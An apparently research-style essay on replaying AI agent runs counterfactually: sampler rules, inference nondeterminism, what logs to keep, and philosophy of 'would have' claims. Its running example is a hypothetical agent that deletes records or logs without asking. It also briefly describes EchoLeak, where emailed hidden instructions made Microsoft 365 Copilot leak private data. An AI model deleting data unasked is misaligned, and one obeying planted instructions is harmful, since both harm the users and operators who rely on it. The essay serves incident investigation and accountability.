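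Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, show that Gumbel-max is not the only stable rule, a question Oberst and Sontag had left open. They also argue that anyone who assumes stability must justify it from knowledge of the subject. In their example, a patient's outcome can be bad, better or best. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. If doctors know the treatment never harms anyone, a patient who had the "better" outcome without treatment could not have had a bad one with it. Stability still allows that switch, because the probability of "better" falls while that of "bad" stays the same. By the formula above, Gumbel-max gives the switch a probability of about 6%.

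Lorberbom and colleagues choose the rule for its usefulness, training a neural network to find one that keeps the right probabilities and minimizes the variance of the estimated difference between two treatments. In one test, with arbitrary payoffs for the outcomes, the variance was 0.50 with Gumbel-max, 0.91 with inverse-transform sampling and 0.21 with the better of two learned rules. When the payoffs rose steadily along the line, inverse-transform sampling did best. They also prove that with three options no single rule can preserve the original outcome as often as possible for every pair of distributions. In the storage example, the order B, A, C preserves the agent's choice in 70% of all runs, Gumbel-max in 63%, and the order A, B, C in 40%.

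A low-variance rule is useful for estimating an average effect, but that doesn't show that a patient's body, or somebody else's software, follows it. Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment could confirm the choice of rule. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max by citing a model of human choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed strength, independent random noise is added to each, and the option with the highest total is chosen. They show that with more than two options, only Gumbel noise makes this process match a language model's probabilities. They describe their argument as an appeal to precedent, and we would still need a reason to believe that the real process has Thurstone's form.

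In the language-model experiments of Chatzi and colleagues, reusing the noise preserved more of the original text with Gumbel-max than with inverse-transform sampling, which laid out the vocabulary along the line in a fixed order. If an edit makes a token near the start of the line more likely, it shifts the boundaries of all the tokens after it, and u may now fall on an unrelated neighbour. This is a reason to choose Gumbel-max when designing a sampler whose replays should resemble the original, but not when investigating an agent that used a different sampler.

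### In software, the rule is in the code

In medicine the rule is always an assumption. Haugh and Singal consider a woman who dies of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refuses to pay for scans. A court asks how likely she would have been to live if the insurer had paid. Nobody knows the rule that turned the state of her tumour, plus chance, into its next state, so Haugh and Singal search over all possible rules and report the lowest and highest probabilities.

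Doctors usually have to estimate the probabilities too. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and learned a model of the disease from their records. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under a new treatment policy. But the new policy was actually worse than the old one. The records left out blood sugar, so the model wrongly predicted that patients would recover once their other vital signs were normal and treatment stopped.

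An AI agent's network computes probabilities, and a short piece of code called the sampler uses them to select an output. An investigator who doesn't have the noise should put the chance of deletion at 46% if the program used Gumbel-max, and at 60% if it used the order B, A, C. The estimate depends on which rule the program used, whether or not stability is an attractive principle.

She can test what the developer tells her about the rule. Experiments with fresh noise can't distinguish the rules, but if the program accepts a seed, she can run two prompts with the same noise. No doctor can do the equivalent with a patient. She could run the original prompt with several hundred seeds, keep the seeds that led to A, and run the edited prompt with those. If many of these runs switch to B and none to C, the program is not using Gumbel-max.

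Karvonen and colleagues report that most modern inference engines use Gumbel-max. Some programs may implement it by dividing each token's probability by a draw from an exponential distribution and picking the token with the largest result. This is the same rule, because minus the logarithm of an exponential draw is a Gumbel draw. Even when programs use this rule, common features of their code can change the counterfactuals without changing the intended token probabilities.

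Sorting is one of them, because a program may sort the vocabulary before applying top-p, a cut-off by total probability. If it then samples from the sorted list, the noise is tied to ranks rather than tokens. In the storage example, an agent that originally took the top-ranked option would do so again, even though that option is now deletion. This also happens with Gumbel noise.

The cut-off can also cause switches that the stability condition rules out, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that Gumbel-max with a cut-off may not be stable. For example, suppose the program keeps only the two most likely options. A, B and C have probabilities 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, and the agent chooses A. An edit then changes the probabilities to 0.46, 0.20 and 0.34. A's probability has grown by a larger factor than C's, so by the stability condition the agent should not switch from A to C. But the cut-off originally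 excluded C, and now it excludes B. If C had a high enough noise value, which made no difference in the original run, C now wins. This happens in 23% of the runs that chose A.

Ravfogel and colleagues treat the cut-off as part of the network's computation. On that view nothing odd has happened, because C's probability rose from zero. Either way, the investigator needs the exact cut-off and the noise for the tokens it excluded. If the program never drew noise for those tokens, the original run contains no fact about what that noise was.

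Speculative decoding is a larger change. To speed up generation, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. In the standard version, the program accepts a drafted token if the large model's probability for it is at least as high as the small model's. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the large model than under the small one. Each token still has exactly the same probability of appearing as it would with the large model alone.

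The sampler rule, however, now includes the small model. Suppose the small model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whether or not the prompt mentions storage. With the same noise, it drafts A both times. After the edit, the program accepts A with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If it rejects A, it must replace it with C, the only option to which the small model gives a lower probability than the large model does. So the agent would have deleted the records with 60% probability and would never have asked, even if the program uses Gumbel-max for every draw. A developer can avoid this by having the large model choose each token with its usual rule and noise, and accepting the draft only where the two agree. Otherwise, anyone replaying the run needs the small model's weights and the noise from the accept-or-reject step.

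### Which old number goes with which new word

An investigator who knows the rule also has to decide which of the old random numbers to use for each new token. Chatzi and colleagues match them by position, so the tenth token in the new text gets the random numbers used for the tenth token in the original.

They explain why the original seed alone isn't enough with an example in which a model writes "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." Someone wants to know how the text would have continued if "blue" had been "purple". If she supplies the text up to "purple" as input and restarts the generator from the same seed, the noise originally used to choose "My" will be used to choose the first word after "purple". If each position keeps its original noise instead, the model in their example goes on to mention the color of lavender.

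Numbering the noise by position works as long as the two texts line up token by token. Suppose an agent wrote "I will delete the logs", where each word is one token, and "delete" had a probability of 0.6 and "keep" 0.4. The investigator inserts "now" after "will", which leaves those probabilities unchanged. The third set of noise, which originally produced "delete", now falls on "now", a word the investigator has dictated. The fourth set, which originally produced "the", now determines whether the agent writes "delete" or "keep". That set is practically unrelated to the original decision, so the replay is a new draw with a 40% chance of keeping the logs. If she gives the inserted word no noise of its own, the third set again determines the choice, and the agent is certain to delete the logs.

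Both procedures are deterministic and reuse the recorded noise. One can defend numbering by position because it follows the program, which would have used an extra set of noise if it had produced an extra token. This gives a definite answer about what this program would have printed, but the answer depends partly on a counter, and another program with the same weights and the same rule might count differently. People who ask whether the agent would have deleted the logs anyway usually want to hold fixed the noise used for that one decision, though philosophers disagree about when to hold chance outcomes fixed. To do that, they would have to choose which token in the new text counts as the same decision, because the code doesn't mark it.

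If the edit is in the prompt, the old and new outputs at least start aligned, because the program can count from the first token of the output. They may not stay aligned for long. A single extra word in the agent's reasoning shifts everything after it, including the action. A developer can limit this problem by using a separate seed for each call to the model, so that a shift in one call doesn't carry over to the next. But whole calls can shift too. If the edit causes the agent to check for a backup first, it may decide about the deletion in its fifth call instead of its fourth, and that decision gets the wrong seed.

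Noise that is out of step also introduces some bias. The winning score has the same distribution whichever token wins, so a token that won with a probability of 0.1 had noise higher than an ordinary draw by log 10, or 2.3, on average. At the same position in the replay, that token is treated roughly as if it were ten times as likely as the network now makes it. This bonus keeps the replay close to the original while the texts are in step, but once they are out of step, it favours an old word where it may not belong.

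An investigator can check how much this matters in a given case. The matching is exact up to the first token where the two texts differ, and it remains reasonable after that if the only difference is one word replaced by another of the same length. If the crucial action comes after a change in length, she can repeat the replay with the noise shifted by a token or two. If the agent does the same thing every time, the numbering probably isn't responsible for the answer. If its behaviour keeps changing, a single replay is no more informative than a single run with fresh noise.

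### When the same token means something else

A replay can produce a strange result even when the old noise and the new text are matched perfectly by position. Pona and colleagues imagine a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and chooses from a numbered list. It picks "2", which means hiding. They then ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where "2" means facing the lion. The replay favours "2" again, although hiding from the bear was the cautious choice.

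Suppose the tokens "1", "2" and "3" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in both scenes. With the bear, they mean facing it, hiding and running away. With the lion, they mean climbing a tree, facing it and running away. If the agent chose "2" with the bear, Gumbel-max with the same noise must choose "2" with the lion, because no token's probability has changed. So an agent that hid from the bear would certainly have faced the lion, even though it faces the lion in only 30% of runs. Stability requires this result too, because the condition applies to tokens regardless of what they mean. An investigator could run into the same problem just by reordering a numbered menu in an agent's prompt.

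The method that Pona and colleagues propose, called Abstract Counterfactuals, works with the meaning of an action instead of its tokens. The user first chooses an abstraction, a label such as "cautious" or "courageous" that applies in both scenes. The method then has three steps:

1. From the label of the original action, infer the noise that could have produced that label.
2. Use this noise to work out how likely each label is in the new scene.
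3. Pick a label with those probabilities, then pick an action that fits it, giving each action its usual relative probability in the new scene.

With the figures above, the agent's probability of being cautious is 0.9 when it meets the bear and 0.7 when it meets the lion. There are only two labels, so if the rule is stable, an agent that was cautious with the bear would have been cautious with the lion with probability 0.7/0.9, or 78%. Dividing this between the two cautious actions gives 11% for the tree and 67% for running away, which leaves 22% for facing the lion.

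Pona and colleagues tried the method on three collections of text. The first was MACHIAVELLI, a set of choose-your-own-adventure games with labels for unethical behaviour, which they used only for illustration. In one scene, the agent picked option "0", which led to physical harm. In a new scene, their method raised the probability of the options that led to physical harm, while token-level replay raised the probability of option "0" regardless of what that option now led to. The new scene also had a fourth option, for which the original run had no noise value. They used zero for the comparison, but any number would have been arbitrary.

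For the second test, they took 250 short biographies and altered the internal workings of GPT2-XL to make it write about women instead of men. The label was the person's profession. For the third, they used Reddit comments, replaced the last token of each prompt, and labelled the model's continuation by its emotion. The table shows how often the most probable label in the counterfactual text differed from the original label. In the rows marked "topic", another language model generated the labels.

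| Texts and label | Model | Abstract Counterfactuals | Token-level replay with inferred noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, profession | GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, topic | GPT2-XL | 12% | 38% |
| Reddit comments, emotion | GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
| Reddit comments, emotion | Llama 3.2-1B | 5% | 37% |
| Reddit comments, topic | GPT2-XL | 27% | 54% |
| Reddit comments, topic | Llama 3.2-1B | 41% | 67% |

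The method preserves the label better, but it was built to do that. A method that always copied the old label would score 0%. The figures can't show which answers are correct, since changing the model might really have turned some of the journalists into lawyers. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging the method's answers over all possible noise gives the model's ordinary probabilities in the new scene. This is a sensible check, but every sampler rule in the storage example passes it too.

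The result can also depend on which of two correct labels the investigator gives the original action. Hiding from a bear is cautious, but it's also a way of not fleeing. Suppose the investigator sorts actions into "flees" and "doesn't flee", and the probability that the agent doesn't flee is 0.4 with the bear and 0.3 with the lion. An agent that hid from the bear would then have stood its ground against the lion with a probability of 0.3/0.4, or 75%, compared with 22% under the label "cautious".

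Abstract Counterfactuals also gives up the advantage that software has over medicine. The program contains a rule for choosing tokens, but none for choosing between labels such as caution and courage. In the MACHIAVELLI games, the scene and the action determine the label, so all the randomness in the label comes from the token sampler, which the method bypasses. The noise behind the label is the investigator's assumption. With two labels, stability is enough to determine the answer, but with 28 professions or emotions she has to pick a rule, and she can't use the code to check whether it is the right one.

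The method therefore infers what Pona and colleagues call "group-conditional outcomes rather than individual ones", and doesn't describe the particular run under investigation. It gives the same answer for any two runs in which the agent hid from the bear, even if their random numbers were completely different, and an investigator who has the original noise can't use that noise. She learns how this agent tends to act in the new scene, given that it was cautious in the old one. She can find this out for a model that she can only query, and it may be more useful to know when the new situation differs so much from the old that the recorded noise can't sensibly be applied to it.

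## Whether deployed agents can be re-run exactly

On most servers, an investigator needs more than the weights, the context, the sampler's code and the random numbers to replay a choice exactly. The model's output also depends on how many other people's requests the server was processing at the same moment. The records leave this out, so they don't meet the fifth premise's requirement that they include every input that affected the choice.

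### How other requests change the text

A network computes its probabilities by adding long lists of numbers, and because a computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1000 + 4 makes 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and the same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, 1000 + 4 still rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 makes 8, and the sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. Graphics processors round in binary and usually keep more digits while adding, but the order affects the last digits in the same way.

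The order of addition depends on how busy the server is, because servers group requests into batches to keep all of a processor's cores working. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores. If a batch contains one row of four numbers, the program splits the row so that both cores have work. Each core adds two of the numbers, and the program then combines the results. If the batch contains four rows, both cores have enough work without splitting, so each adds whole rows from left to right. The row above would come to 1010 when the server is quiet and 1000 when it is busy.

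The results of the programs that compute a language model's probabilities don't normally depend on which core finishes first, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains. Engineers often blamed that unpredictable order for differences between runs, which is mostly wrong for language models. An identical batch gives results identical to the last bit, but the batch changes as other users' requests arrive and finish, and no user can see it.

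Usually the rounding makes no difference to the text. In the earlier example, DELETE beat ASK by 0.21, far more than rounding is likely to shift a score. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the sampler picks. The network then computes later probabilities from a different text, so they may be very different. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of changing, a 1,000-token response would be unchanged only 37% of the time.

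Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which removes sampling noise. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Asking again would therefore have reproduced a given response at most about one time in thirteen. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

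In 2024, Atil and colleagues repeatedly ran hosted models with settings that should have made them deterministic. In Zhao and colleagues' summary of the results, every model's output varied, and the gap between the best and worst task scores obtainable from the repeated runs reached 70%. Yuan, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the number and type of graphics processors also affect the output. They found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

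Different text does not always lead to a different action. "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct answers for Feynman's birthplace, since Queens is in New York City. But in *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. An agent that calls its model a hundred times has many more chances to act differently.

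### The cost of removing the effect

An engine can avoid this by adding each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch, which engineers call batch invariance. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. The ordinary engine took 26 seconds on a test, the lab's unoptimised version took 55, and an improved version took 42.

Operators largely confined deterministic inference to debugging and verification, and *LLM-42* (January 2026) suggests that the loss of speed is one reason. The paper describes a batch of eleven requests of which only one needed a reproducible answer. The engine had to use the slower, deterministic method for all eleven, and its throughput fell by 56%.

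During 2026, new methods reduced the slowdown from making a model's output exactly repeatable. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast arithmetic but process each prompt alone and pad every later batch to the same size, which gave 15 to 324% more throughput than an existing batch-invariant mode. Xin and colleagues fix only the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for those engines' own deterministic modes. In a test with batches of four, *BlockLock* (2026) protected a chosen request with 0.5 to 0.8% more delay than ordinary padded batching. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant arithmetic into its model's software and reports minimal overhead in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

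Developers want reproducibility mainly for training. Reinforcement learning can collapse if the program that generates the practice texts and the program that learns from them round numbers differently. So investigators may get reproducible agents as a by-product, even if no one funds the work for the sake of accountability.

An engine's "deterministic" setting still needs testing. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared raw scores bit by bit in two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, both engines' deterministic modes produced mismatches in every type of test. Most such mismatches are probably too small to change a token, but they show that a guarantee for one model may not hold for another.

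One of these tests restarts a response halfway through, as an investigator might. The model originally produced the earlier tokens one at a time, but on the restart it receives them as a block, so the engine may add the numbers differently. With Llama, one version of SGLang's deterministic mode gave matching results in only 3 of 384 comparisons. Qin and colleagues' own engine gave matching results in all 5,488 of their comparisons. They also proved, under stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler, that its scores don't depend on batching, caching or how the engine divides up the prompt. Their engine is still slower than the ordinary ones.

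All these guarantees assume a fixed installation. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude changes to the hardware, the software version, the number format and the number of processors that share the model. An investigator who re-runs the agent two years later needs the same kind of machine as well as the same files.

### What hosted services allow

Companies that rent a model over the internet can't choose the engine, and the services have been offering them less control over randomness. One of OpenAI's interfaces lets developers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration behind each response, but its current reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks both as deprecated. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that setting a seed will make responses repeatable, only that it will make its best effort. It recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. The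 user who started the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* couldn't find a seed setting in Responses. Microsoft, which offers the same two features on its Azure cloud service, warns that responses may vary even when the seed and the fingerprint are the same.

Developers can usually specify a fixed version of a model, but they can also use a name whose underlying model changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on November 24, 2026 the company changed the model behind the name "chat-latest", and that it will keep doing so regularly. A log that contains only that name doesn't identify the weights. Providers also withdraw fixed versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists older image models that the company said in June 2026 it would remove on December 1. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside can run it again unless the weights are public.

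Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to replay an agent that used a hosted model, with the temperature at 1.0. They sent three requests again, byte for byte and with the same seed, and none of the four resulting pairs of responses matched. The sample is tiny because 52 of the 56 repeated calls came after the agent had left its original path, so their requests differed from the original ones. The service may also have ignored the seed without reporting it. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched, as did two complete runs. Shah likewise observed exact replay from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

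### Copies that agree with one another and are still wrong

To re-run an agent exactly, an investigator has to restore the rest of the program as well as control the model. She can easily miss a gap in what she restores. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment with snapshots, the restored copies agreed with each other but not with the original.

The researchers had checked each copy with a hash, a short code that changes if any saved detail changes. The hashes always matched. When the researchers deliberately introduced 45 errors into saved fields, the check caught them all. But it could not detect that the snapshots lacked the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, because it covered only saved fields.

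By the time of a snapshot, the live run had already used part of this sequence of random numbers, but a restored copy with the same seed began at a different point. The copies differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states (38%) at the lower rate of tool failure and 20 of 24 (83%) at the higher one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculate that unrelated random numbers would have produced differences in about 45% and 84% of states, so restoring the seed without the correct position was hardly better than having no seed.

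Saving the position solved the problem. Rebuilding the state by re-running the recorded steps from the beginning also worked in all 24 cases, because the program then used up the same random numbers. An investigator who lacks the position can therefore sometimes recover it if she has the seed and a complete record of the earlier steps.

The script that stood in for the language model retried failed tools until they succeeded, so every run ended with the same result. A researcher who checked only that result would have seen perfect agreement. A real agent might respond to an unexpected error by trying something else, perhaps something harmful, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure this.

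Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should publish a replay certificate, which is a measured rate at which restored runs match the original when nobody has edited anything. Restored runs must be compared with the live run or with one rebuilt from the start, since copies can all share the same mistake. For a claim about one particular run, the continuations must be identical when they share the same randomness. For a claim about how often something happens, restored and live runs need only produce similar results, within a margin set in advance. They found no such certificate among the earlier methods they reviewed. Shah's software calculates how often replayed actions match, but his paper gives no figure.

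This demand is reasonable and often easy to meet, because the investigator only has to replay the unedited run and compare it with the log. But a good certificate doesn't guarantee that the edited run is right. After an edit, the agent may use a tool it didn't use in the original run, and the result may depend on something nobody saved, as with the password reset in Liu and Lu's AppWorld example.

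### Missing records and missing facts

Xin and colleagues express a model's output as a function of the prompt, the seed, the model, the installation and its settings, and the state of the batch. In the two-equation loop, the batch state is more noise in f_A, and the position of the random stream that made the tools fail is more noise in f_S. Both had definite values during the original run, and together with the other inputs those values determined what happened. If nobody recorded them, the investigator may be unable to recover the answer, but that is no reason to think there wasn't one.

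The investigator must also decide what batching to assume for the edited run, a problem similar to matching old noise to new text. Suppose the edit makes the agent write a longer plan before it acts. The server would then have computed the action a few seconds later, alongside different requests. The investigator could assume the same batch sizes as before, or try to work out from the server's queue which requests would have been there. If the decisive tokens are nearly tied, the two approaches may give different answers. A batch-invariant engine avoids this problem because the batch doesn't affect its output.

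She can also check whether the batch could have changed the action. In the replay with the strong warning, ASK scored 1.04 higher than DELETE, and no plausible rounding error would reverse that. For a longer response, she could look for points where the two highest-scoring tokens are very close, and continue the replay from each. If every branch leads to the same action, she doesn't need to know the batch.

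### What to record

For an exact replay that doesn't rely on luck, somebody has to keep all of the following.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact tokens sent to the model at each call, after any trimming or compaction | The visible conversation may differ from what the model read |
| The model's weights, and those of any smaller model that drafts tokens | The same name may refer to different weights later |
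| The sampler's code, temperature and cut-offs | These turn probabilities and noise into tokens |
| A seed for each request, or the generator's state at each call | One seed for a whole run doesn't show which numbers each call used |
| The engine's version and settings, and the type and number of processors | Any of these can change the order of additions |
| The batch at each step, unless the engine is batch-invariant | The batch can change the order too |
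| Every tool result, and snapshots of the environment that include its random streams | An edited run may need results that the original never requested |
| The version of the software that runs the agent | It assembles the context and decides what to leave out |

Recording the batch may not require keeping other people's conversations. Zhao and colleagues found that most standard operations give a request the same result anywhere in a batch of the same shape. An investigator could therefore, in principle, replace the other requests with dummy requests of the same sizes. Some common operations are exceptions, including one way of computing attention over long texts.

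OpenAI can replace older material in an agent's context with encrypted items, so the agent's operator cannot record the exact context in readable form. xAI does something similar and tells developers that they may store the item and send it back but must not alter it. The operator can therefore save what they sent to the service without knowing what the model read. If they suspect that a safety instruction was lost in the replacement, they need the service's help to find out.

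In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that every incident report name the exact version of the model and system, and give details such as the temperature and random seeds where these aren't sensitive. They say developers and the companies that deploy agents should also keep complete logs of each component's inputs and outputs, including the model's reasoning and the state of its tools, and share them with investigators on request. For serious incidents, they propose giving investigators supervised access to the same model version in the same runtime environment, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface.

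Investigators outside these companies rarely get anything like this. Ezell and colleagues note that two prominent public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and contain no activity logs. They also discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by emailing hidden instructions. The public notices describe the attack but omit the logs and reasoning that might show why the agent followed the instructions. Even the companies may not have the evidence for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the services stored nothing unless the law required it.

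The evidence is also divided between the company that deploys an agent, which usually has the tool results and the visible conversation, and the service that runs the model, which has the weights, the engine and any random numbers it kept. Neither can replay the run alone. Ezell and colleagues give seeds, version and temperature as examples of runtime settings, but these are enough to reproduce the model's side of a run only if the engine is batch-invariant and the investigator can still use the same installation.

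## Whether a deterministic program makes "would have chosen" true or false

Suppose an investigator has all these records and the right kind of machine, and the unedited run replays perfectly. She adds a warning to the prompt, and the program prints ASK where it had printed DELETE. She wants to report that the agent would have asked if someone had warned it. The replay shows what the program computes from one exact set of inputs. Whether that makes her claim true depends on what "would have" means, which philosophers have debated for more than fifty years.

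### One closest world or several

Most theories use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. To judge "if A had happened, C would have happened", we consider the worlds most like ours in which A happens, and check whether C happens there.

Robert Stalnaker, who proposed a theory of this kind in 1968, assumed that exactly one such world is closest. C either happens in that world or doesn't, so either "C would have happened" or "C would not have happened" must be true. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. David Lewis, whose theory appeared in 1973, allowed several worlds to tie for closest. On his view, C would have happened only if it happens in all of them. If C happens in some of them but not in others, both statements are false, and we can say only that C might have happened and might not have.

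Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, point out that conditional excluded middle implies a fact about how any unflipped coin would have landed. Ordinary speech seems to support the principle, even though this consequence sounds extravagant. "It's not true that the coin would have landed heads" sounds equivalent to "the coin would not have landed heads", as it should if one of the two outcomes must hold. Their title suggests that this apparent support may be an illusion. Mandelkern, in *Talking about worlds*, defends the principle by appealing to people's confidence in such claims. It seems reasonable to be 50% confident that a fair coin would have landed heads, but if Lewis were right, we should be certain that this claim is false.

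These theories agree about a replay with one exact prompt if the closest worlds are those with the new prompt and the old weights, sampler and noise, because the program prints the same output in all of them. The dispute is over whether those are the right worlds to consider, and whether the investigator's sentence specifies one exact prompt.

### The argument from chance

Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that nearly all claims about what would have happened are false. For example, a coin that nobody ever tosses might have landed tails if someone had tossed it, so it's false that it would have landed heads. Hájek thinks this holds even if the chance of tails is only one in a million.

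He defends the claim by arguing that a contradiction follows if a very high chance is enough for "would". If the one-in-a-million coin were tossed 100 million times, each toss would have a very high chance of heads. By this principle, each toss would land heads, so they all would. But about 100 tails are expected in that many tosses, and the chance of getting none is about 4 in 10^44, so by the same principle the coin would not land heads every time. Hájek therefore rejects the principle, however high a chance it requires.

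According to quantum mechanics, almost any process has a tiny chance of going wrong, so Hájek concludes that even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false. He still accepts that people can reasonably say such things. The problem looks much worse for an agent's choices. With the strong warning in its prompt, the agent in the earlier example asks in 70% of runs and deletes the files in 30%. By Hájek's reasoning, it might have deleted them anyway, so the investigator shouldn't say that it would have asked.

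Two stories by Stalnaker, quoted by Hájek, show why recorded noise makes a difference. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. They disagree about the result, and one of them is right, though they will never know which. In the second, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says neither is right, and Hájek says both are wrong.

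The agent's run is like the story in which the coin has landed. The sampler had already drawn 0.3 for DELETE and 0.5 for ASK, and the warning changes only what those numbers are added to, so the replay doesn't need to draw new ones. This is true even if the log is lost, because the program still drew those numbers. The other story applies when the edited run needs a random number that the original program never drew and the numbers came from a physical source of chance. A seeded generator would have produced a definite next number.

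A stray particle could still flip a bit in the processor and change the output. Hájek would think this chance enough to make the investigator's sentence false, but he makes an exception for counterfactuals whose "if" part guarantees the outcome. She could therefore write that if these exact tokens had gone into this program with this noise, and the computer had worked as designed, the output would have been ASK. Hájek could accept that claim, because the output follows from those conditions by arithmetic, but it is much narrower than the one she wanted to make.

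### Morgenbesser's coin

This answer to Hájek relies on keeping the old noise, and someone could object that a different prompt deserves a new draw. Philosophers have debated the same question using an example from Sidney Morgenbesser. In the version in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism* (Phillips 2007), a man called Chump tosses an indeterministic coin and bets on heads while it is in the air. It lands tails. Chump says, "If I had bet tails, I would have won." He seems to be right, even though nothing had settled how the coin would land at the time he placed his bet.

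Chump's remark is a problem for a simple view that Ahmed, in *Out of the Closet*, calls the suppositional theory. On this theory, our confidence that B would have happened if A had happened should equal the chance of B given A, judged from a time when A was still possible. Chump is then only 50% likely to be right, and the agent with the strong warning has a 70% chance of asking, the same as when the program is run with fresh noise. Replaying the recorded noise instead keeps the result of the draw, just as Chump keeps the result of his coin toss when he works out what would have happened if he had bet differently.

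The usual defence of Chump is that his bet had no effect on the coin. Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, describes a consensus that the bettor would have won, and a widespread belief that any theory must appeal to causal independence to explain why. That requirement would make the definition circular for philosophers who want to define causation in terms of counterfactuals. Loewenstein argues that there is good reason to doubt that the bettor would have won. The circularity doesn't affect the investigator, because she isn't trying to define causation and can see from the code whether the prompt affects the random-number generator.

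Phillips's phrase "closet determinism" suggests another explanation, that people agree with Chump because they secretly think the coin was bound to land tails. That would be a mistake about an indeterministic coin, but not about a sampler with a recorded seed, because the seed settled the numbers in advance.

But some things that happened after the change can't be held fixed. In a case usually credited to Pavel Tichý, a man always wears his hat in bad weather and decides at random in good weather. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing it. Few people would say that he would certainly have worn it if the weather had been good. *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin* quotes Lewis admitting that he would like to know why such cases differ from Morgenbesser's. Lewis considered giving some weight to approximate similarity between worlds, so that a world where the coin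 still lands tails counts as closer. The paper objects that winning a large bet instead of losing it might make that world less similar overall.

Causal independence may also be the wrong test. In *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence*, Noordhof imagines Fred, who takes his hat without noticing the rain. The rain didn't cause him to take it, but if the weather had been dry, he might have noticed that and left the hat at home. Noordhof therefore prefers to ask whether the change would have altered the outcome's probability.

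The agent's random noise passes both tests if the generator that produces it doesn't use the prompt. The later tokens fail both, so the replay recomputes them. The mix of other requests on a busy server may also fail if the edit changes how much the agent writes.

### Ten ways to word a warning

Even with the noise fixed, "if someone had warned it" doesn't specify a prompt. Suppose the investigator writes ten warnings and replays the run with each. In this run, the agent asks instead of deleting whenever the probability of DELETE falls below about 0.55. Seven of the warnings lower it that far and three don't. Although each replay has a definite result, the claim that the agent would have asked if someone had warned it may be neither true nor false.

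Hájek has an argument about such cases that doesn't depend on chance. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is false because Baghdad isn't in Italy, and adding Naples, Venice and Florence to the list doesn't make it true. Hájek treats the "if" part of an ordinary counterfactual as a long list of ways it could come true, so one exception makes the whole claim false. For example, if a thin glass has one small tough spot on its base, it's false that the glass would break if something struck it, since the blow might land there. By this argument, three bad warnings out of ten are more than enough to make the investigator's sentence false.

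Lewis would compare the ten worlds by how closely they resemble ours. If they tie, he reaches the same verdict as Hájek. If one wording is closest, perhaps because the developer had already drafted it, the result for that wording determines whether the claim is true. Stalnaker needs a single closest world, and when nothing favours one over the others, he can say that the claim is neither true nor false. On his view, it is still true that the agent would have asked or would have deleted.

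In a structural causal model, an intervention sets a variable to a particular value. "A warning" doesn't specify one value of the prompt, because a warning can be worded in many ways. Someone has to choose a wording or report a weighted average of the results across wordings.

| View | "It would have asked" | "It would have deleted" |
|---|---|---|
| Hájek | False | False |
| Lewis, all ten wordings equally close | False | False |
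| Stalnaker, nothing favours any wording | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Lewis or Stalnaker, one wording clearly closest | Depends on that wording | The opposite |
| Structural causal model, equal weights | 70% | 30% |

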